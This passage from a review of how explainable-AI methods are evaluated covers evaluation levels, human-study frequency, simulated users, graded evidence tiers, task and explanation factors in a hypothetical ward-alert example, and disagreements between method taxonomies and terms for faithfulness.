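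Researchers can avoid this problem by recording who the participants were and what they did before naming the level. Leguy and colleagues describe an existing scheme for human studies that separates the task, the participants and the study design. The meal experiments suggest that it is also worth recording whether participants could finish the task without looking at the explanation.

### How often researchers test with people

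Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five included a user study. Anecdotal evidence doesn't belong to any of the three levels, so the record needs a separate entry for it. Otherwise a coder might call a paper functionally-grounded just because no people took part.

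Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure, 0.7%. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research. They kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and discarded 16 of these as off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237 papers and found that 128 had tested the method with people, which is 54% of the papers scored and 0.7% of the 18,254.

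The two surveys differ by a factor of almost thirty, mostly because of how they counted. Nauta and colleagues looked inside every paper in their set, while Suh and colleagues looked inside only the 253 and classified about 18,000 others as having no human test based on their titles and abstracts. Suh and colleagues searched for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test", "trial" or "interview", but their list of words omitted "study". An abstract that mentioned only "a user study" or "an experiment with 40 radiologists" would not have matched.

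The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, and the true share may be far higher. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would put the share at only 7%, but they didn't check a sample of the unread papers to measure the error. One in five is more believable for papers that introduce methods at large conferences, though it may not hold for other papers or later years.

Suh and colleagues' scoring rules are more useful than their headline. They gave no credit to papers that compared explanations with labels people had written earlier, or that trained a method on human data, because nobody in those studies had used the explanations. They also found weak tests among the 128 papers. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, some only asked participants whether a method was explainable, and others compared their explanations with deliberately poor ones that contained grammatical errors.

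Both figures combine studies of experts on real tasks with studies of volunteers on simple ones. Application-grounded tests must be rarer than user studies as a whole, and they are often small. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that they typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. If 14 of 20 clinicians prefer an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 88%, which includes the 50% expected if clinicians had no preference. The record should therefore include the number of participants as well as the level of evaluation.

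### Simulated users and language-model judges

Some researchers now replace human participants with software. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to do the task a volunteer would do. The agent receives the same information as the volunteer, including the explanation, and learns from examples with known answers. If it does better with one type of explanation than with another, the first type contains more information useful for the task.

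They compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used results from an earlier human study. The second was deciding whether a model's output would rise if one input increased. The third was judging whether a model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age had replaced the true age for some people. They recruited 80 online workers for each of the last two tasks, 20 for every type of information. The table gives the accuracy of their best-informed agents alongside people's. SHAP, like LIME, scores how much each input contributed to an output.

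| Task | Information shown | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of increasing an input | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Finding the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67% | 41% |

When one explanation helped the agents much more than another, it helped people more too. But people could still make mistakes where an agent made none, and small differences between explanations in the agents' results didn't reliably appear in people's. On the second task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, although the difference in people's results was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should use agents to choose which explanations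 to test on people, not to replace the people.

Simulated users therefore belong at the functionally-grounded level. An agent's accuracy is a proxy for human accuracy, so it needs validation on people. Chen and colleagues provide some validation for three tasks, but using their agents on another task would require more. The record should also name the task that the software simulated, so that readers can find human experiments to check it against.

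The same experimental design can fall at either of two evaluation levels. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, a model's answer to it and a second question about the same material, then guesses how the model will answer the second question. It guesses once without and once with an explanation of the first answer, and any improvement measures what the explanation added. The test is human-grounded if the predictor is a person and functionally-grounded if it is a language model, even if the language model's guesses seem human.

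A language model can also act as a judge and rate how clear or convincing an explanation is. This belongs at the functionally-grounded level too, but it is weaker evidence than simulation. Researchers can check a simulated user's guess against the actual answer of the model being explained, but they have no such check for a rating. The meal experiments show that even real people can give a higher rating to the explanation that helps them less. The record should name the judging model and its version, because a different model may give different ratings.

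### Predictive, descriptive, relevant

Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They organize evaluation by three requirements for an interpretation, rather than by who tests it. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is essentially how faithful the interpretation is to what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem.

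The model's errors in predicting outcomes are separate from the surrogate's errors in reproducing the model's predictions. If the bank's model correctly predicts whether a borrower will default for 80 people out of 100, and a simple surrogate gives the same prediction as the model for 95 of them, the surrogate describes the model fairly well. But it correctly predicts whether a borrower will default for between 75 and 85 people, depending on whether the five disagreements fall where the model was right or where it was wrong. An auditor checking the model for discrimination cares mainly about how often the surrogate matches the model, while an economist studying why people default also needs the model to be accurate.

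Murdoch and colleagues observe that these aims often conflict. Simple models are easy to describe accurately but may fit complicated data badly, while complicated models fit well but are hard to describe. When accuracy is low, they recommend checking the interpretation against outside evidence, such as another experiment.

These requirements complement the three levels. Researchers can measure predictive accuracy on held-out data and some aspects of descriptive accuracy without participants, but they can't establish relevance without considering an audience. If a record lists only "human-grounded", readers can't tell which of these qualities the experiment measured. Volunteers in a forward simulation might fail to predict the model's output because the explanation was unfaithful or because they didn't understand a faithful one. A separate test of descriptive accuracy would help distinguish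 these cases.

### Whether graded tiers are an improvement

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) make these requirements the first of five tiers in a scheme they call TRUST. They intend the later tiers to require progressively stronger independent evidence. At each tier, they grade a method as robust, partial or unaddressed.

The table shows their grades for two of the four methods they assessed. Iterative random forest finds combinations of features that matter together, such as pairs of genes. Generative causal testing produces short descriptions of what a region of the brain responds to, then tests those descriptions on people in a scanner, using stories written by a language model.

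| Tier | What the evidence should show | Iterative random forest | Generative causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model is accurate, and the interpretation is faithful and relevant | Robust | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts or sources support the interpretations | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | The interpretations are stable and mean the same to different readers | Robust | Partial |
| 4 | The method works across dozens of data sets and in controlled tests | Partial | Partial |
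| 5 | New experiments confirm what the interpretations suggested | Robust | Robust |

A random forest combines many decision trees. The iterative version refits the forest several times, favouring the features that mattered most in the previous round, and looks for features that appear together on a path through a tree. It repeats the search on resampled data and keeps only the combinations that recur. Sanchez and Yu's main evidence comes from studies of gene regulation in fruit flies and of a human heart disease.

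A method can do well at a higher tier without being robust at the lower ones. Iterative random forest is robust at the fifth tier but only partial at the second and fourth, and generative causal testing reaches the fifth tier without being robust at any of the four below it. Sanchez and Yu warn that the language-model summaries in generative causal testing may oversimplify or invent what the underlying model learned. A brain scan could confirm such a summary even if the summary described the model badly. Evidence at the fifth tier is therefore of a different kind and can't make up for a weakness at the first.

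The evidence for the random forest's top grade is also uneven. In the fruit fly study, published experiments supported 16 of 20 pairs that the method had prioritised. Sanchez and Yu count this comparison with the literature at the second tier and again at the fifth, although they define the fifth tier by prospective experiments. The heart disease study meets that definition, because laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes or gene combinations that the method suggested. That is impressive, but with only five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

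Sanchez and Yu say that developing iterative random forest inspired the scheme, so the method's good grades are not surprising. Yu also helped to develop all four of the methods they graded. They give no cut-off between "partial" and "robust", and no independent coders repeated the grading. Their accompanying reporting card can't solve that problem unless different people fill it in the same way.

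The tiers still add questions that the three levels omit. Someone who records only "application-grounded" needn't say whether the explanations were stable, the reviewers were blinded, or the finding held on other data. These questions would work well as separate fields, because recording only the highest tier reached would hide gaps that separate grades reveal.

The heart disease study would then need three evaluation entries. The first is an expert review on a partial version of the real task, in which cardiovascular biologists reviewed genes without knowing which were the method's top candidates and which were random or middle-ranked. The second is the laboratory confirmation of four out of five suggestions. It is application-grounded even though nobody measured how well the biologists understood the explanations, because Doshi-Velez and Kim count the discovery of new facts as success in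 an application. The third is a functionally-grounded test on simulated genetic data containing no interactions, in which the method controlled its false discovery rate.

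## Recording the features of the task and of the explanation

Two studies can address the same need at the same evaluation level and get opposite results because, for example, one gave doctors thirty seconds per case and the other gave them an hour. The last two questions in the classification record cover such differences. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed four features of the task that might determine which explanations help: its scope, what the problem's formal statement leaves out, the time available, and the user's expertise. They added five features of the explanation: the form of its basic units, how many there are, how they are organised, how they combine, and how it handles uncertainty.

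They presented all nine as hypotheses and suggested isolating each one in simple experiments with people. Some are really questions, such as how well people understand uncertainty, with no predicted answer. Even when they say a factor matters, they often don't say in which direction, so anyone predicting a result has to supply the direction.

Suppose a hospital ward uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate in the next few hours. When a patient's risk is high, a nurse's handheld screen shows an alert with five feature attributions, and the screen clears after thirty seconds. The nurse has to decide whether to call a doctor now or check the patient again later.

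### Scope and incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim predict that people need global explanations for scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local ones for justifying a particular decision. A usable scale for scope has three values: one case, a named group of cases, and all cases. The middle value is useful for questions about groups. For example, a ward manager might ask why the model raises so many alerts for patients with chronic lung disease. If she receives two hundred single-patient explanations, she has to find the pattern herself. Because the scope of the task and the scope of the explanation can differ in this way, the record should list them separately.

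The first question in the record already asks what the problem formulation leaves out. As a task factor, incompleteness has an area and a severity. The area is the part of the formulation with the gap, such as the inputs, the constraints, the costs or the model's internal structure. For severity, Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a spectrum of questions about self-driving cars, which converts easily into a three-point scale:

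1. Someone has a specific list of scenarios to check, such as sensor readings that make the car leave the road.
2. Someone can name a general property, such as safe urban driving, but can't list every scenario.
3. Someone is generally curious about how the car makes decisions.

They predict only that different gaps call for different explanations. A sharper prediction is that explanations add little at the first point, where engineers can just run the tests, and more at the second. Researchers could test this by asking auditors to examine a lending model with and without explanations. Half the auditors would receive a list of possible biases, and the other half would be told only that the model might be unfair.

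None of the experiments described below varied scope or incompleteness. Both are hard to isolate, because changing either one usually changes the whole task.

### Time

The time available is naturally recorded in seconds, but the record should also include what happens when time runs out. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the evidence and explanations disappeared and participants had to decide. Other researchers show a countdown that people can overrun. The time people actually take belongs with the results. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many studies that measured it, and a coder could easily mistake it for the time available.

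*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied how people use AI recommendations when hurried, but did not directly test whether they need shorter explanations. Online volunteers prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but valid one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation was a single intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation. Volunteers under time pressure saw a sixty-second countdown for each puzzle, which they could overrun.

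In one experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes either with the countdown or without it.

| Result | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy score with advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Seconds per puzzle with advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Wrong or inferior advice followed, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Wrong or inferior advice followed, advice shown after an initial answer | 36% | 44% |

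People under pressure followed much more of the AI's bad advice when they saw it first. Their accuracy hardly fell, because most of the advice was good. The same behaviour would presumably have lowered their accuracy more with a less accurate AI.

But in an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown, and the share of bad advice they followed rose only from 51% to 56%, which wasn't a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues think that people who had worked under pressure kept their fast habits afterwards. This is plausible, but only one of the two experiments supports an effect of time pressure. The explanation also always came with a recommendation, so the results don't show how the explanation itself affected hurried people, or whether a shorter one would have helped.

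Other work shows how much different explanations slow decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. Compared with no explanation, the second decision took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with a text description. If a nurse needed eight seconds for an unexplained alert, those ratios would give 15, 26 and 32 seconds, so the text description would exceed a thirty-second limit.

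An explanation can also take attention away from other evidence, which on a ward might include the patient. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that the explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding about. People valued the explanations, but their confidence and their acceptance of the AI's recommendations didn't change significantly.

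### Expertise

Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experience to affect how people group information. For example, a clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions. They also suggest that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

The evidence on that preference is mixed. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, experts wanted compressed signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement, while trainees found such signals insufficient. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), some participants wanted more information and others worried about overload. These results may be compatible with the original suggestion, because an expert checking one answer doesn't need the detail she would want when inspecting a whole model.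 If so, predicting the effect of expertise also requires knowing the scope of the task.

Those studies concern what people want, whereas *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how people performed, and grouped them by whether they knew how to solve each problem. People who had no idea did much better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. People who knew how to solve the problem could check the answer themselves. Those who were unsure seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the AI's reasoning. The effect of knowledge may therefore not be linear. But the team chose participants without expertise in the subjects, so the results can't show how professionals would behave.

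There is also some evidence that different kinds of expertise have different effects. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people who knew the subject area preferred global surrogate models, while machine-learning experts examined the steps the software took to build the model. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better. The record therefore needs two scales, one for the subject and one for machine learning. Each could run from 0 (no training) through 1 (in training) and 2 (qualified) to 3 (specialist).

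### What an explanation is made of

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. They borrow the idea from psychology, where a chunk is whatever a person handles as one item. Someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA in the letters CIAFBINSA handles three items instead of nine.

The form of a chunk can be a raw feature such as a pulse of 120, a derived feature such as "neurological disorder", or an example such as a past patient. It's safest to record the form along with one chunk copied from the study. In the experiments with meals in the previous section, people caught more of the AI's errors with photographs than with ingredient lists, which supports the hypothesis that the form affects how useful the explanation is. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) provides less clear evidence. Counterfactual explanations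 came closest to improving people's accuracy, but the team found no differences in accuracy between the kinds of AI support.

The form of an explanation alone does little to predict how well people can use it. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, people used prototype-based explanations from five image classifiers to predict the classifiers' decisions. They got between 85% and 96% right for four of the classifiers but only 49% for the fifth, ProtoPool, in which one prototype can belong to several classes. A record that contained only "prototypes" would not distinguish ProtoPool from the others.

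The number of chunks looks like the easiest factor to record. Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested it most systematically in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't get distracted. The explanations were if-then rules, which the researchers wrote by hand, for recommending meals or medicines to aliens. Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or work out whether changing one observation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

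The researchers varied one or two features of the rules at a time. The table shows how much longer correct answers took on average.

| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining new concepts by name instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
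| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The effect of repetition wasn't significant in either setting. The effects of extra lines and terms were significant in only one setting after correction for multiple tests. According to the text, this was the meals setting, but according to the reported p-values, it was the medicines setting. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

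Each new concept added about five times as much time as each extra line, but the comparison isn't quite fair. People could skim past a line that didn't apply, while every new concept was necessary for the answer, so it added a step of reasoning as well as something to read. Lage and colleagues use "cognitive chunk" only for a newly defined concept, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for any basic unit of an explanation. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, the experiment varied the organisation of the chunks as well as their number. A coder who copied "5 chunks" from the paper would leave out most of what the participants read.

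### Fewer features and visible workings

A short explanation might help people predict a model's output without helping them make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both effects in four experiments with 3,800 lay people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model appeared to use either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

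The first experiment included 1,250 people. Those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the others, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the reported test statistics. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although they would have done better to follow it.

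Seeing the formula also made it harder for people to catch a bad prediction. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in a repeat with lower prices.

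Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people, so they highlighted the unusual apartments. The difference between people who saw a formula and those who did not then nearly disappeared. People who saw a formula with eight features also had the worst results on several measures. Gambetti and colleagues likewise found that explanations in clinical studies often increased cognitive load, although the explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence. It therefore seems reasonable to predict that using fewer features will make a model's output easier to anticipate, but not that it will improve decisions.

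None of the nine factors covers whether people saw the model's workings, or when. Timing seems to matter too. In another apartment experiment, people first estimated every price without the model. Those who later saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw one in the earlier experiments. In the alien experiments, people also relied less on bad advice when they answered before seeing it, at least under time pressure. A field for "what participants saw, and at what point" would be useful.

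### Structure, interactions and uncertainty

Compositionality is the extent to which an explanation organises its chunks into larger structures. A ward alert could define "possible shock" as low blood pressure with a fast pulse and then use that term, or it could list both conditions each time. One simple measure is the number of layers of definition between what the user reads and the raw measurements. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that structure can limit how much a person has to process at once.

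In Lage and colleagues' experiments, naming the concepts slowed people down. With three concepts, the separate definitions added three lines, which would account for only about three of the extra 8 to 13 seconds. But these concepts were new to everybody. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which people could sometimes predict a program's output faster when they recognised the concepts. A nurse who says "shock" every day might find the named version quicker.

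Structuring an explanation can help even when it introduces no new names. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) gave 44 people recommendations on a simulated smartwatch. One version explained each recommendation in ordinary text, and another filled in four labelled slots for the person's goal, activity, object and location. People responded 2.7 seconds faster with the slots than with the text, but they were fastest with no explanation. They also rated the slots as taking less effort to read than the text, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

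The slots raised acceptance by about seven percentage points compared with either text or no explanation. Participants judged whether a recommendation suited somebody in a video, so there was no right answer to check their judgments against. They may have accepted more good recommendations, or just more recommendations regardless of quality. The text version could scroll, so the slots may have been faster partly because they were shorter.

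A feature is monotone if increasing it always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. Pulse is not monotone in the ward model, because very slow and very fast pulses are both dangerous. Features interact when the effect of one depends on another, as when low oxygen is less alarming in a patient with chronic lung disease. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the features a model uses, the interactions between them and the features that are not monotone. These counts make a usable scale, but they are proxies, and the paper proposes them without testing them on people.

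Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether people find some combinations more natural than others. A reasonable prediction is that people will anticipate a model better when it has few interactions and monotone inputs. *Human knowledge models* limits rules for quick mental use to four yes-or-no variables, each used once, and four simple operators. It excludes linear regression because few people can multiply decimals in their heads. These limits are a design assumption based on research on memory and calculation, not a finding about explanations.

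The record should include whether the explanation shows uncertainty, in what form (words, a percentage or a range), and what the uncertainty applies to. For example, "70% likely to deteriorate" expresses uncertainty about the prediction, but the attributions can also be uncertain, because methods such as LIME use random samples and may give slightly different numbers each time they are run.

An experiment on this factor has to vary how certain the AI seems separately from whether it is right, as the fact-checking experiment did. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether people respond to the stated certainty or notice the errors themselves. Wang and colleagues instead used uncertainty to decide when to show the explanation, opening it automatically only when the system's confidence was low. People accepted fewer recommendations than when the explanation was always open, and many disliked the extra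 effort of opening it themselves. This result doesn't show how well people understand uncertainty.

### A full record for the ward alert

Suppose the five attributions are for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse and an illness score that the hospital calculates from twelve measurements. The researchers ask 40 ward nurses to respond to 30 recorded alerts. Half the nurses see the attributions, and half see only the alert.

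| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | A nurse decides whether to call a doctor now or check again later |
| Gap | The model can't tell a real oxygen reading from a loose sensor |
| What the explanation allows | Noticing that an alert depends on a doubtful reading |
| Evaluation | Application-grounded, partial task, 40 ward nurses |
| Scope | Task: one patient. Explanation: one patient |
| Incompleteness | Area: inputs. Severity: 2 of 3 |
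| Time | 30 seconds, then the alert disappears |
| Intended user | Ward nurses |
| Tested users | Nursing 2, machine learning 0 |
| Form of chunks | Four measurements and one derived score, such as "oxygen 86%: +9" |
| Number of chunks | Five, one of which combines 12 measurements |
| Compositionality | One layer, for the score |
| Interactions | Attributions add up, but the model has interactions and pulse is not monotone |
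| Uncertainty | None shown |
| What users saw, and when | Attributions with the alert, before examining the patient |

With a complete record, a reader can change one entry and ask what should happen. The evidence for the answers varies a great deal.

| Change to the alert | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** a manager asks about all alerts | Single-patient attributions help her less than a summary | Not varied in these experiments |
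| **Incompleteness:** the software detects loose sensors | The attributions add less | Not varied in these experiments |
| **Time:** ten minutes instead of thirty seconds | Nurses follow fewer false alarms | Mixed: one of two experiments |
| **Expertise:** student nurses respond | They want more detail and may be easier to mislead | Mixed, mostly from preferences and lay people |
| **Form:** five similar past patients instead of attributions | The errors nurses catch change, in an unknown direction | Some support that form matters |
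| **Number:** two attributions instead of five | Nurses predict alerts better, but may not decide better | Supported for predicting a model |
| **Compositionality:** the alert defines two unfamiliar terms | Nurses respond more slowly | Supported for invented terms |
| **Interactions:** a model without them | Nurses predict alerts better | Not varied in these experiments |
| **Uncertainty:** the alert adds "70% likely" | Unknown | No clear result |

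Each prediction is for a single change, and the effects of combined changes may not add up. At Lage and colleagues' rate of six seconds per new concept, two unfamiliar terms would add about twelve seconds. That would hardly matter to somebody with ten minutes, but it is 40% of the time the nurse can see the alert. It's also difficult to change only one entry. Showing five past patients keeps the number of chunks at five, but if each patient comes with twenty measurements, the nurse has a hundred numbers to read.

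### Mistakes in filling in the record

The ward record lists the intended and tested users separately because coders can easily confuse them. Swaroop and colleagues introduce their work with doctors in emergency rooms and told their participants to act like doctors, so a hurried coder might enter "doctors" for the tested users. But the participants were online workers who didn't need medical knowledge, so the correct entry for medicine is 0. The team says it doesn't know whether experts under time pressure would behave the same way.

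Researchers should also measure what participants know instead of assuming it. In the study of false trust, the team deliberately chose people without expertise, but some of them still knew how to solve particular problems.

Another mistake is to count chunks with different amounts of content as equal. In the ward alert, "pulse" stands for one measurement and the illness score for twelve. If breathing rate is one of the twelve, it contributes to two of the five attributions, which a nurse adding up the numbers may not realise. The score may still be a single chunk to a nurse who uses it on every shift, while a volunteer would need to learn what it contains. The record should therefore include the number of chunks, the content of any unusually large one, and whether the tested users already knew it.

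Coders also make the mistake of recording expertise in medicine and in machine learning on one scale. They could record both an experienced nurse and a data scientist as "expert". The nurse knows that an oxygen level of 88% can be normal for someone with chronic lung disease. The data scientist knows that an attribution of +9 compares this patient with some baseline, such as an average patient, and doesn't mean that raising the oxygen level would lower the risk by nine points. Each could misread the alert in a way the other would not. If a study tested ten of each and reported only that "experts" caught 60% of the false alarms, the nurses might have caught 90% and the data scientists 30%.

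## Agreeing on names and categories for methods

The record for the ward alert describes what the nurse sees, but it doesn't name the method that produced the five attributions. To find all the studies of that method, a researcher needs to know what kind of method it is and what other authors call it. Surveys of the field, the obvious place to look, often disagree.

Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that proposed, contained or cited taxonomies of methods. He chose papers he considered representative rather than searching systematically. The papers shared three distinctions: whether a model is interpretable by design ("ante-hoc") or needs a post-hoc method, whether a method is model-agnostic or model-specific, and whether it explains locally or globally. He also found four ways of building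 a taxonomy.

| Approach | What it sorts methods by | Typical categories | Whom it suits, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | How the method gets information from the model | Perturbing inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | People developing new methods |
| Result | What the method produces | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | People choosing a method for an application |
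| Conceptual | Several separate dimensions | Ante-hoc or post-hoc, local or global | People who want an overview, including interdisciplinary researchers |
| Mixed | Conceptual distinctions first, then a mixture | Simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | Newcomers |

Speith based these matches on what each audience would want to know and didn't test them on readers. The last match is doubtful because Speith warns that the layout of a mixed taxonomy is misleading, and newcomers are the readers least likely to notice. The layout lists "visual" and "local" beside "simplification" and "feature relevance", as if each method belonged to only one category. LIME arguably belongs to all four, because it fits a simplified model to one case, scores the features, and often shows the scores in a chart.

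He also describes three field-wide problems. First, some names are misleading. "Explanation by simplification" means building a surrogate model, but a reader could easily take it to mean simplifying the original model, which is called "architecture modification". Second, taxonomies disagree about which categories are important, so "human-centric methods" and "textual explanations" each appear in only one of them. Third, taxonomies put the same method in different places, even when their categories are roughly comparable.

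### Names, dimensions and facts

Expanding each label into a full sentence about the method is a simple way to diagnose a conflict. If the sentences mean the same thing, the authors differ only over a name. If they mean different things but can both be true, the authors were answering different questions, so they differ over a dimension. If they can't both be true, at least one author is wrong about a fact. The table applies this test to conflicts that Speith found.

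| Method | Conflicting labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model / explanation by simplification | Name |
| LIME | Surrogate model / feature importance | Dimension |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation / example-based explanation | Dimension |
| TCAV | Concept model / meta-explanation | Mostly dimension |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based / using the model's structure | Looks like fact, but a rule is missing |
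| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based / local perturbations | Looks like fact, but a rule is missing |

"Surrogate model" describes what LIME builds and "feature importance" describes what the user learns from its weights, so a record could include both.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a model's output. A developer might supply pictures of stripes, find the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes them from other pictures, and calculate the share of zebra pictures for which a step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. The label "concept model" describes the content of this explanation, and "meta-explanation" describes how the method works. But Speith describes meta-explanations as working on the output of other explanation methods instead of on the model. TCAV uses the model's internals directly,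 so "meta-explanation" fits only if the term also covers methods that combine results from many single cases.

The conflict over DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is the hardest to diagnose, because both taxonomies sort these methods by how they work, yet place them the opposite way round. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure, a category that also includes gradients.

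Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both attribute the difference between a model's outputs for the actual input and a reference input, such as a black image, to the input features. Integrated gradients moves from the reference to the actual input in small steps and averages the model's slope along the way. DeepLIFT compares how strongly each unit in the network responds to the two inputs and passes the differences back to the input features. Suppose a model squares its only input, the input is 3 and the reference is 0. The slope rises steadily from 0 to 6 and averages 3, so integrated gradients multiplies 3 by the change in the input, also 3, and gets 9. DeepLIFT credits the whole change in the output, which is also 9, to the input.

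DeepLIFT and integrated gradients therefore both use altered inputs and the model's structure. McDermid and colleagues may have focused on DeepLIFT's use of differences instead of slopes, and Samek and Müller on the many altered inputs in integrated gradients. They may agree on what each method computes, but they lack a shared rule for classifying methods that fit both categories. Without one, an analyst who pools "perturbation-based" studies will include DeepLIFT and exclude integrated gradients under McDermid and colleagues' taxonomy, and do the opposite under Samek and Müller's.

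Four of the mixed taxonomies in Speith's review disagree on a matter of fact. Two present visual and local explanations as exclusive to model-agnostic methods, while the other two also allow them for model-specific methods. A heat map made from a network's gradients is model-specific, local and visual, so the first two taxonomies are wrong. Factual conflicts like this are the easiest to settle because one counterexample is enough.

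### The many words for faithfulness

Researchers name the qualities of an explanation as inconsistently as they name methods. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists terms that others have used for faithfulness or something close to it: accountability, trustworthiness, descriptiveness, descriptive accuracy, transparency, fidelity and robustness. Some authors write only "explainability" and assume that it includes faithfulness. Plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, is also called "persuasiveness".

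It would be a mistake to replace all of these words with "faithfulness", because some of them refer to different tests. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests to three assumptions:

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** Researchers who assume this check how often a surrogate reproduces the model's decisions, which they usually call fidelity.
- **A model reasons similarly about similar inputs that it treats similarly.** Researchers who assume this check whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, which they often call robustness.
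- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** Researchers who assume this erase the parts that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes.

An explanation can be robust without being faithful. Suppose a bank's software tells every refused applicant that late payments were the reason. This explanation never changes, so it is perfectly robust, but the model may have refused many applicants for other reasons. Murdoch and colleagues' term "descriptive accuracy" is nearly a synonym for faithfulness, whereas "robustness" describes one property that a faithful explanation might have. Anyone classifying a study should therefore record which test the researchers ran and what score they got before adding the general term.

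"Trustworthy" is the riskiest word on the list, because readers can take it to mean plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, yet none of the highlights would describe the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for grading faithfulness rather than treating it as yes-or-no, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. A field for faithfulness should hold a score for a particular model and task.

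### Competing repairs

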